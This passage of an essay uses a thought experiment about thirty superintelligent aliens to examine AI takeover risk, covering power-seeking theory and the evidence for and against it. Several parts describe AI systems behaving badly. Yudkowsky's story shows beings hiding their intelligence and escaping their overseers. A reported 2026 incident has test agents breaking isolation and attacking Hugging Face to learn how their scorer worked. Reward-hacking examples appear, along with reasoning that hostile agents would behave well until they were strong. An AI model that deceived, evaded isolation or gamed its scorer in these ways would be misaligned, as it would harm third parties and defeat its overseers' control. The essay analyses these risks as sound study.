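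Popularity might help the aliens gain power. A commenter in the frontpage thread pointed out that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, an earlier chatbot model, then brought it back after enough users defended it. Another replied that players had also got Blizzard to bring back the original version of *World of Warcraft*, and asked if that made the game a superintelligence. He was right that people can love a product without taking orders from it. But weak beings mostly need protection, and a popular alien would be hard to deport.

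### Choosing sides

Aliens who can't beat humanity might still decide which humans win. A small party in a parliament can have this kind of power. Suppose two parties have 49 seats each, a third has two, and a majority is 51. Any two parties can then form a majority, so the party with two seats has as much formal voting power as either of the large ones. It loses all of that power if the large parties agree to work together, or if one of them gains two seats.

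The aliens would look for a similar position between rival companies or countries. A government that would rather have nobody employ aliens may still employ them if it thinks its enemy will.

Small groups have taken over large societies before. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by August 1521 he had taken Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, discussed both cases in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He argues that a small group can take over a much more populous region with only a moderate lead in technology and in strategic and diplomatic skill, partly by exploiting local divisions.

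Many historians give the Spaniards less of the credit. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasises the native allies who did most of the fighting. Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan with around a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies, many of them Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the city with aims of their own. Smallpox had reached the city the year before and killed its emperor and a large part of the population. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father, and Atahualpa had just fought a civil war against his half-brother.

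The historians' version weakens the idea that a few brilliant men can conquer an empire, but it supports the alliance route fairly well. The Tlaxcalans weren't fools, and they used Cortés to destroy an enemy and won some privileges for it, but they then lived under Spanish rule for three centuries.

Still, Dynomight's aliens lack most of what Cortés had. They have no steel, horses, smallpox or reinforcements. They would have only his diplomacy, and there is no reason to think that diplomacy alone would have brought down Tenochtitlan. Cortés also wasn't obviously more intelligent than the people he defeated, so his success doesn't show how much an IQ of 300 would add.

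We also remember successful expeditions more than failed ones. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida, and only four of the expedition's members eventually reached Mexico City.

### Learning a lot from a little

So far the aliens have used what humans already know. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) puts humans in the aliens' position and explores how much further a clever enough group could get by thinking.

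In the story, the average human has an IQ of 140 on our scale. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one per second, in what seems to be a code. The signal lasts about six weeks, and astronomers record about four million bits, or half a megabyte. Scientists work out that it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years later and a third ten years after that. Physicists infer the other world's laws of motion from the differences between the pictures.

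Humanity realises that it lives in a simulation and that the beings running it are not very intelligent. The humans pretend to be stupid too. They study their hosts' psychology, talk them into granting internet access, and read their physics papers. Then they solve the hosts' equivalent of protein folding, the problem of predicting what shape a protein will take. They send orders to laboratories and use stolen money to pay an unsuspecting outsider to mix some vials that arrive in the post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which let the humans act directly in the hosts' world. All this takes three days for the hosts and half a billion years for the humans.

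Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of the evidence of his senses. The limit on what anyone can learn from data is high. On average, a single bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Picking one hypothesis out of N equally likely ones takes at least log₂ N bits, which is about 20 bits for a million hypotheses and 40 for a trillion. Half a megabyte provides far more information than that, as long as the bits aren't repetitive and are relevant to the question.

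Clever beings can list the possible theories without much data, but they need the right data to choose between them. This is a problem for the story's most famous claim, Yudkowsky's statement that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a possible theory by the third frame of a falling apple. He allows that it might still prefer Newton's theory. Those frames would give it no grounds for preferring Einstein's, because the two theories' predictions for an apple falling near the Earth differ by roughly one part in a billion, and a webcam can resolve perhaps one part in a thousand.

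The humans in the story also have advantages that the 30 aliens lack. They think about 60 billion times faster than their hosts, and a hundred million of them take turns at the work. But the aliens could learn from a library instead of having to start from flickering stars. An ability to learn from little evidence would help them most when no one has much, such as when they meet a stranger or try to guess whether a rival government is bluffing.

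The weakest part of the story is the vials. The humans design machines in simulated physics, and the machines work. In reality, about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, although each looked promising in a laboratory. This is Kelly's complaint about "thinkism". A commenter on Astral Codex Ten made the related point that even the more plausible stories of an overnight takeover need much more automated infrastructure than exists. Many experiments also can't be sped up. Learning what a drug does to people after ten years takes ten years.

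Cleverness can cut the number of experiments even when it can't make each one shorter. Suppose that one of 1,000 chemicals has the property you want and each test takes a month. Someone who tests them one at a time will need about 500 months on average, or nearly 42 years. Someone who sees how to test mixtures can try half of them together, then half of whichever group contains the right one, and so on, and will finish in ten months. Few real problems divide this neatly, and even this search still takes ten months. So the need for experiments is a strong argument against a takeover in three days, but a weak one against aliens who have 20 years and can pay people to run the laboratories.

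### Why clever people don't already run the world

The cleverest people don't have most of the power, as we might expect if intelligence led to power. A commenter in the frontpage thread noted that most start-ups consist of very bright people trying to sell a $20 subscription, and that most of them fail.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, gave the most careful version of this objection in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that a brain works only as part of a body, an upbringing and a culture, and that most of our ability to solve problems is stored outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions. A better brain in the same circumstances would therefore soon meet other limits. As evidence he cites people with extraordinary IQs, most of whom lead unremarkable lives. The psychologist Lewis Terman, who began tracking about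 1,500 very high-scoring Californian children in the 1920s, found decades later that some of them had ordinary jobs. His testers had turned away William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who later won Nobel Prizes in physics.

Larger studies partly support Chollet. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) asked whether great intelligence distinguishes people in the best-paid jobs, using the records of 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory test for military service. The abstract, reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2023), describes a strong overall link between ability and pay. Above €60,000 a year, though, average ability stopped rising, at the equivalent of an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the people just below them. According to Linköping University (2023), ability also didn't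 explain differences in prestige between doctors, judges, professors and members of parliament. One of the researchers told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck and the social environment a person is born into probably play a major role at the top.

Other researchers dispute the plateau. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, written partly in response, finds that the relationship between ability and earnings gets steeper near the top, whether one looks at average ability at each level of earnings or average earnings at each level of ability.

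Keuschnigg and colleagues looked at how clever rich people are, but for the aliens we want to know how rich very clever people get. Geniuses are so rare that most rich people could be only fairly bright even if nearly all geniuses got rich.

Studies of leaders have found similar results. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used military test results for about 1.3 million Swedish men and found that the typical chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. That is good but not exceptional, and many men who scored higher did not run large companies. *Can super smart leaders suffer from too much of a good thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) studied 379 middle managers. Colleagues' ratings of their leadership rose with IQ up to about 120 and then declined, perhaps because people find it hard to follow someone who thinks very differently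 from them. An alien might have this problem badly, though it could also notice and learn to speak more simply.

All of this is good evidence that a modest edge in intelligence doesn't reliably bring power, but much weaker evidence about the aliens. The Swedish army usually reports its results on a nine-point scale whose top score covers about the best 4% of men, so a man with an IQ of 130 can get the same score as a man with an IQ of 160. Nobody in any of these studies was close to the aliens' 13 standard deviations above the mean. A reader of The Argument observed that someone with an IQ of 130 may not plan better than someone at 120, but almost certainly plans better than someone at 80. Competing executives differ little in intelligence, so luck, charm and rich parents can decide the outcome. Those things seem unlikely to matter as much when the gap is much larger, but no study of humans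 can confirm this.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski illustrates the point about circumstances in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), where he says that Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip if they were stranded on a desert island. That is true, and aliens who landed on a desert island would also have a serious problem. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) replies that an AI could start from all of humanity's accumulated knowledge. The aliens could do the same if they landed among people, and they could buy chips from Intel instead of making them.

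Cegłowski also asks how Stephen Hawking would have got an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking was far cleverer than the cat, but he couldn't have persuaded it or forced it in. Einstein was strong enough to try force, but the cat would still have put up a good fight. Perhaps the aliens would be just as helpless with us. MIRI answers that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to catch the cat. The more important difference is that people, unlike cats, act on abstract arguments, sign contracts and respond to blackmail, so someone who has only words can get much further with us than with any animal.

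Cegłowski argues that a large advantage in intelligence and weapons isn't always enough to win, and his best example is Australia's 1932 war on emus. The government sent soldiers with machine guns to kill the birds, which were damaging farmers' wheat. The emus scattered into small groups, most of them escaped, and the army went home.

MIRI answers that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptive side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and they now use traps, poison and birth control. The emu case also supports this, because the Australian authorities later turned to bounties, which worked much better than sending the army. Hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934.

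The Australians could lose the first round against the emus and try again, because the emus had no way to stop them. But if the aliens frightened people early on, a few police officers could quickly arrest them and end their project. Until they had powerful protectors, the aliens would have to avoid fights and offer terms that people were glad to accept.

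## How harm could come about without malice

The spaceship scenario gives the thirty brilliant aliens no reason to hurt anyone. They might become very powerful and use their power to found a good university. Anyone who finds the ship worrying therefore needs to explain where the harm would come from.

Malice, in the sense of wanting others to suffer for its own sake, is one possible source of harm, and film aliens often have it. *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* (2025), a blog post, lists torture by sadists among the ways visiting aliens could harm us, but its writer thinks deliberate cruelty is too human a motive to expect from a truly foreign form of life. Many of the other harms on the list are based on what humans do to other species, and few require ill will.

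A being can harm you without malice if it doesn't care about you, if it cares somewhat but wants something you need, or if it cares a great deal but misunderstands what is good for you. Even if the aliens did nothing harmful themselves, humans could do harm by using them or fighting over them.

### Side effects

The Xerces blue was a small butterfly that lived in the sand dunes of western San Francisco. As the city grew, builders covered the dunes with houses, and nobody has seen the butterfly since the early 1940s. The builders had nothing against it, and most had probably never heard of it.

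Smith's *Aliens May Think Humans Are Stupid* describes a paper by Konrad Szocik and Rakhat Abylkasymova about aliens whose minds are so unlike ours that they don't notice we are intelligent. Such aliens might kill people by accident, much as we kill insects on a road. But they wouldn't see us as a threat to eliminate.

Dynomight's aliens would have to work through people, so their side effects would come from things they invented and we adopted. The work of Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, shows how large such effects can be. In 1921 he discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead, mostly from petrol, had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or 2.6 points each. Later in the 1920s, Midgley helped develop the first CFCs as a safe replacement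 for the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators, but the CFCs damaged the ozone layer.

Midgley wasn't trying to hurt anyone with leaded petrol or CFCs. Nobody in 1930 knew what CFCs would do to the ozone layer, but doctors already knew that lead was a poison. Midgley himself had to take a long holiday to recover from lead poisoning, and the companies went on selling leaded petrol.

Aliens with an IQ of 300 would presumably be better than Midgley at foreseeing harms like the damage to the ozone layer. Foresight alone wouldn't have prevented the harm from leaded petrol, because the people selling it had been warned and carried on.

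### How little concern would be enough

Humans now go to some trouble to protect butterflies, so perhaps far more powerful beings would do the same for humans. Paul Christiano, who developed the training technique used to make ChatGPT polite, has argued that very little concern for us would be enough for an AI to spare us. He is considering an AI that has already taken over and can use resources far beyond Earth, and he guesses that killing us would increase its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth.

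The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is $100. Humanity spends far more than that on many things it barely cares about. In a comment on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano says that humans care about the preferences of other agents ("not much, just a little bit!") even when those agents are powerless. He thinks there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it.

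Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more pessimistic. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he argues that a completely indifferent AI wouldn't have to choose between the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things, because it could take both. If it surrounded the Sun with collectors, the Earth would freeze anyway. It might also try to get rid of us because people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a serious rival.

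Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about us even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". The AI has to care about the right thing, and keep caring about it as it becomes more capable. An AI with a faint liking for something roughly human might prefer a redesigned version of us. Soares points to horses, whose numbers fell after the car arrived. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. People keep many of the remaining horses because they like them, and have bred them to suit their own tastes.

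Christiano's arithmetic seems right for an AI with that many resources. But he can't show that an AI that cared slightly about us would treat us in a way we would like. Most people would say they care a little about chickens, yet people keep more than 20 billion of them at any time, mostly for meat and eggs.

He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thinks complete indifference is one of the less likely causes, and that a war between AI systems, or violence by an AI too weak to take over safely, is more likely. Sparing humans requires almost no sacrifice from a being that controls the Sun, but it may require a large one from a being that is losing a fight. Slight concern therefore protects us least from beings that are only somewhat stronger than we are.

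### Wanting the same things

In 1905 Los Angeles began buying land and water rights in the Owens Valley, a farming district more than 200 miles away. The city wanted the water so that it could grow, but the farmers wanted it for their crops. The city's aqueduct opened in 1913, and by about 1926 Owens Lake, which had covered some 100 square miles, was dry. Farmers blew up parts of the aqueduct several times. Los Angeles had no quarrel with the farmers and had paid for most of what it took, though many of the early sellers didn't know that the buyer was a city.

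Water is useful for almost any purpose, so fights over it are an everyday example of instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of nearly any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took care to prevent it. Bostrom argued in 2012 that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples include staying alive, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming better at thinking, and acquiring technology and resources.

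Russell's standard example is a robot that has to stay switched on to fetch the coffee. Likewise, aliens who came to Earth only to write music would have to eat, stay out of prison and pay for a concert hall.

Bostrom's version leaves a gap between what would help an agent and what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The next is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs the third, much stronger claim that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

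Thorstad, a philosopher, says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The composing aliens might likewise have values that would stop them from taking power from us, even if it would be useful to them. Predicting whether they would take it requires knowing what else they care about, which nobody in the scenario knows.

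### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove something about this mathematically. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and four co-authors. Their agent lives in a world with a finite number of states and moves from one to another. Each state carries a fixed reward, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent always follows the best possible plan. The power of a state s is then, roughly, how well an agent could expect to do from there:

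Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward from the best plan that starts in s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. E averages over all the rewards we think the agent might have, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

Turner and his co-authors take any set of rewards and shuffle them among the states in every possible way, so they don't assume any particular rewards. Suppose that the futures open to an agent in state A include a copy of the futures open to it in state B, with the labels changed. Their first theorem is that at least as many shufflings give A more power than B as give B more power than A. Their second is that moving towards the larger set of options is the best choice under at least as many shufflings as moving towards the smaller one,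 as long as no other action leads to either set.

An agent can have reason to stay on even if it has no survival instinct. Suppose it can either switch itself off permanently or stay on and settle in any one of nine other states, and each of the ten states is randomly given a different reward. If the agent is patient enough to care only about the reward in its final state, it will choose the state with the highest reward. That state is "off" in only 10% of the possible assignments, so staying on is the best choice in the other 90%.

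The theorems are about agents that plan perfectly and maximise a sum of rewards. They don't cover how anyone would train such an agent, and they don't show that it would take resources from others. Turner and his co-authors conjecture that it would tend to.

Thorstad says that avoiding shutdown is a long way from seeking to disempower humanity. He also shows that the counting argument can easily be reversed. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. In the ten-state example, replacing "off" with 81 sheep-counting states means that 90% of the shufflings now favour Dreamland. If the counting argument is sound, we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike, the number of states is not a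 good guide to its behaviour.

Dreamland seriously weakens the counting argument. It weakens the underlying idea less, because differences between ways of being off matter little for nearly any purpose, while the things an active agent can do differ in ways it might care about.

Thorstad's last objection is that shuffled values aren't values the agent could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more shufflings that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit any. Similarly, an AI's values depend on its training, which doesn't work by shuffling them.

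This seems right, so no theorem of this kind can replace evidence about training. The shuffling fits the aliens a little better, because nobody on Earth influenced what they want, though evolution isn't a shuffle either.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires as they are, and keeping more choices open. He doesn't find a general bias towards acquiring resources. The biases he does find can conflict. Trying to take over the world might give the agent more choices later, but it leaves a great deal to chance. Asked about a particular decision, Gallow replied that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out". Thorstad follows Gallow in arguing that getting rid of humans could reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to deal with.

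Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He says an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for different outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. This argument applies fairly well to survival, because a living agent can usually get the same result as if it had died by doing nothing, and it can also do other things.

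In most real choices, though, every option involves giving something up. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise any one outcome to a 25% chance and leaves the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should take A, which guarantees a good result, rather than B, which gives a 92% chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome should take B, for a 25% chance instead of 11%. Neither option gives more power in general, so we can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

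Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what agents will do when they live among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up things like a quiet private life. The exception is an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because nearly every goal makes it attractive to be able to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain.

The aliens would start out in that second situation. Suppose they value full control of the world at 1, prison at 0, and their current life at q. If that's all they care about, they should try for control only when their chance of success is greater than q. They would need a chance above 90% if they had a pleasant life worth 0.9, but only above 10% if they lived in a guarded compound worth 0.1. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the danger depends partly on how we treat the aliens. Even if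 the temptation to seize control is weak when they land, it could grow as they gain influence and their chance of success rises.

One person can also have power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so obliging that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. The people of Los Angeles and the Owens Valley, however, wanted different things, and the water could only go to one place.

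### Intelligence without ambition

Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear superintelligent AI confuse intelligence with motivation. He says humans are both intelligent and inclined to dominate one another only because both traits evolved through the same competitive process. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue similarly in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the drive to dominate comes from our history as a social species, and that a machine would have no such drive unless somebody built it in. LeCun has pointed to orangutans, which are clever, mostly solitary and not interested in dominating others.

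Pinker and LeCun's point is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to want power for its own sake, but the long argument doesn't say that it will. The long argument's orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from motivation. Pinker and LeCun's point doesn't rule out harmful side effects, which Midgley caused without wishing to dominate anyone. Nor does it rule out misguided help or humans misusing the AI's abilities.

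In a public exchange with LeCun in 2019, Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Someone in the room might switch it off, and the robot can disable that person. Its best plan is to do so, however small the chance of being switched off, even though it has nothing resembling ambition. LeCun replied that people would have to be very stupid to build powerful machines with such objectives and no safeguards. The robot is dangerous because it values nothing but coffee, which is also Thorstad's point about the bank. Russell and LeCun's real disagreement is about how hard it is to add the other values.

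LeCun's confidence also depends on what people will choose to build. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks they will build systems with a good deal of independence. In *ASI existential risk* (2025; "ASI" is artificial superintelligence), he points out that personal assistants, trading systems and military robots all work better when they can act on their own, so developers will find them satisfying to build and investors will find them profitable. That doesn't show that anyone will build in a drive for power. But systems without such a drive can still compete with people if they pursue their goals persistently and need things that other people are using.

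Pinker and LeCun's argument is less reassuring about the aliens than about AI. The aliens presumably evolved, and beings who can crew a spaceship together are probably social. By LeCun's reasoning, they could well share some of our desire for status.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2026, AI agents caused harm with no apparent malice. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and acted to contain them.

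The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. In August 2026, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

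The harm was a break-in at a real company and the work of tracing and containing it. OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. This was serious for the companies involved but very far from the end of civilisation.

Still, the case fits the theory rather well. Knowing how you will be judged helps with almost any aim, and in pursuing that information the agents harmed a company they had no apparent grudge against. Nobody had to give them a drive to dominate. Although they were far from superhuman, several hundred of them worked together on something their developer didn't want.

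It is weaker evidence that much more capable systems would seek power over humanity. A test of hacking ability rewards breaking into things, so these agents were already looking for ways in. An agent that was booking holidays might never have started. About 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't join the attack, even though their surroundings were identical. METR also had to infer the motive from what the agents wrote and did. A more capable system might understand better that its developers would object and so hold back, or it might go ahead anyway and be harder to catch.

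### Unwanted help

Between 1973 and 1976 the government of Tanzania moved at least five million people into planned villages, according to James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). President Julius Nyerere wanted them to have schools, clinics and clean water, which the state couldn't easily bring to scattered farms. Officials burned some people's houses to make them leave. Many of the new villages were too far from good fields, and harvests fell, though drought was partly to blame. Nyerere seems to have sincerely wanted a better life for the people he moved, but he was more certain than they were about what that life should look like.

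The aliens could make the same mistake on a larger scale. Szocik and Abylkasymova's aliens might want to protect life on Earth and still have, as Smith says, very different ideas about what helps and what harms. Their intelligence would also make them hard to argue with. A farmer could correctly tell a Tanzanian official that the soil was bad, but few people would trust their own judgement against thirty aliens who had been right about everything so far.

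Russell's example for AI is a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks it has given everyone alive tumours, because that is the quickest way to run the trials. Real systems have gone wrong in less alarming ways. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomato plants it could see. The agent put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Another system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the top of the red brick. It stood the red brick on its end without stacking it.

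Thorstad doubts that mistakes like these will grow into catastrophes, because the agents in the examples were very simple and modern language models understand a lot about what people want. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

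A system with that much general knowledge is unlikely to mistake a bucket for a watering can. But its answer to a hypothetical question shows only that it can predict what people would object to, and it might still do those things to complete a task. OpenAI's agents would probably also have said, if asked, that breaking into a stranger's company is wrong. Thorstad's stronger argument is that no known example of this kind comes close to the degree of misalignment that a catastrophe would need.

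The aliens, at least, could find out what we want by asking. Nyerere's officials could have done that too.

### Fighting over the aliens

At the end of the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted Germany's rocket engineers. The Americans brought over more than 1,600 German scientists and engineers, starting with a rocket team of just over a hundred led by Wernher von Braun. In October 1946 Soviet troops rounded up more than 2,000 specialists, many of them in a single night, and put them on trains to the east. Von Braun's group built a missile that carried nuclear warheads and, later, the rocket that took people to the Moon.

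Thirty aliens with an IQ of 300 would be a much bigger prize than von Braun. Any government that got hold of them would worry its rivals, and the rivals might start a conflict before the aliens had produced anything. People could die in that conflict even if the aliens never made a decision of their own.

Nielsen thinks something like this is the central danger of superintelligence. He thinks the amount of power a superintelligent system makes available matters more than whether the system escapes human control, because that power is dangerous whether machines or people hold it. People have often treated others terribly when nobody could stop them. Nielsen mentions the colonial powers, which often destroyed indigenous societies out of indifference rather than malice.

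Nielsen's argument starts from the fact that deep knowledge can be used for good or ill. Quantum mechanics led to computer chips and much of modern medicine, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons, and nobody could have had the chips and medicine without risking the weapons. A system that is very good at discovering useful truths will also discover dangerous ones. Its makers can train it to withhold those, but armies and other developers will set different limits. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model far more helpful with dangerous biology.

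Very few people would want to use such knowledge to destroy the world, but there have been some. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that set out to bring about the apocalypse, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. It attacked people with chemical weapons and killed dozens. Nielsen worries that AI would give groups like this the competence they have mostly lacked.

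Nielsen concludes that much alignment research may be making things worse. It makes AI systems more pleasant and so easier to sell, which helps fund more powerful ones, and it does nothing about people who build systems without the same restrictions. His main example is Christiano's technique. He says he has never so desperately hoped to be wrong. He may be at least partly wrong, since an AI that reliably refuses to help a cult is safer than one that doesn't, and the same research could help people defend themselves. But he is right that if an AI does exactly what its owner wants, its safety depends on the owner.

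The aliens might be safer than AI in one respect, because they could refuse to work on weapons and no one could retrain them to comply for a few hundred dollars. But a government could threaten them, or ask for something that looked harmless. Physicists working on quantum mechanics in the 1920s weren't trying to build a bomb, but their work helped make one possible.

Nielsen thinks the best reply to his argument is that societies usually deal with new dangers as they appear, and would have superintelligent help in doing so. Midgley's CFCs are an example of societies responding in this way without such help. Two chemists warned in 1974 that the gases would destroy ozone, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. Nielsen accepts that this approach works well most of the time, but he doubts it will work if dangerous inventions arrive much faster than institutions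 can adapt. Even the response to CFCs was slow, with thirteen years between the warning and the agreement.

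## Why good behaviour would not settle the question

Most of these dangers would be easier to deal with if people on Earth knew what the aliens wanted. Simply asking them would not settle this, because they would presumably say that they came in peace whatever their plans were. Saying so is easy and would help them either way.

Economists call this cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener can't check. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, a speaker can reveal everything if they share the listener's interests, but can't say anything the listener should act on if their interests are directly opposed.

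*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses communication between a speaker and a listener whose interests partly align. The speaker knows a number that the listener needs for a decision affecting them both. When their interests differ, the speaker reports only a range that contains the number. The closer their interests are, the more precise the report can be.

Suppose the aliens know what share of a research budget we should spend on fusion power, while we consider every share from 0 to 100% equally likely to be right. They want us to spend 10 percentage points more than is best for us. If they added ten to the true figure, we would subtract it, which would give them a reason to add twenty. In the standard version of the model, where each side's loss grows with the square of the error, the most they can credibly tell us is whether the right share is above or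 below 30%. If they want us to overspend by 25 points, they can't credibly tell us anything. The model assumes that we know how far their preferences differ from ours, which is what we are trying to find out.

Evidence we could check would be more useful. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. In those models silence is suspicious, because a speaker with good news would have shown it. The aliens could perhaps prove where they have been by opening their ship's log, but it is hard to think of a document that would prove what they want.

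### Signals that cost something

Job applicants have much the same problem as friendly aliens, because anyone can claim to be a good worker. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how an employer could still tell applicants apart. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. Education of level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a required level, and 1 to everyone else.

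If the required level is 1.5, a less productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. He would get 1 without studying, so he doesn't study. A more productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she does. The employer can then tell them apart perfectly, even if the course taught nobody anything. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the workers this way, since everyone studies if it is below 1 and nobody does if it is above 2.

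A friendly gesture from the aliens would be evidence of good intentions only if hostile aliens would lose too much by copying it. Even a generous gesture may not meet this condition. Hostile aliens might give us a cure for cancer if they expected our trust to help them take the planet later.

Spence's employer also learns over the years what a diploma is worth by watching the people he has hired. We have no such experience with aliens, so we wouldn't know which of their gestures usually go with good intentions.

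### Why hostile aliens would behave well

Governments face a version of this problem when another country is growing stronger. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a weak but rising state has good reasons to cooperate whether or not its goals are compatible with those of stronger states. If it reveals hostile goals early, stronger states will try to stop its rise, whereas if it waits, it can pursue those goals later from a better position. Yoder's example is China's cooperation with US-led institutions in the early 2000s. American observers couldn't infer much from this, because a China that meant to overturn those institutions one day would have cooperated too.

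The aliens would start out weaker than any rising state, so hostile aliens who were patient would behave almost exactly like friendly ones in the early years.

Game theorists have studied this sort of patience. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) examined why players in a long game might act early on to get a reputation for being tough or benevolent. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) modelled someone who has to decide whether to trust a partner with unknown motives. The partner becomes credible by being reliably useful, and in some situations can then gain by exploiting that trust.

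In the Second World War, the British gained Germany's trust and then used it to mislead Germany about the Normandy landings. German intelligence believed that Juan Pujol García ran a network of 27 agents for it, most of them in Britain. He had invented them all, and he worked for the British, who called him Garbo. For two years he sent the Germans a lot of accurate information, much of it harmless or too late to use. On 9 June 1944, three days after D-Day, he told them that the landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. German commanders kept strong forces near Calais for weeks, and in July the Germans awarded him the Iron Cross.

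### How much a good record is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect. If B means that the aliens have bad aims and G means that they have a good record, then

P(B|G) = P(G|B) × P(B) / [P(G|B) × P(B) + P(G|not B) × P(not B)]

P(B) is the probability we gave to the aliens having bad aims before we saw their record. P(G|B) is the probability that aliens with bad aims would have a record of good behaviour.

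Suppose we start at 20% for bad aims. Friendly aliens behave well 99% of the time (anyone can have an accident), and strategic aliens, who have bad aims but hide them, do so 98% of the time. After a good record, the chance of bad aims is

(0.98 × 0.20) / (0.98 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.80) = 0.196 / 0.988 ≈ 19.8%.

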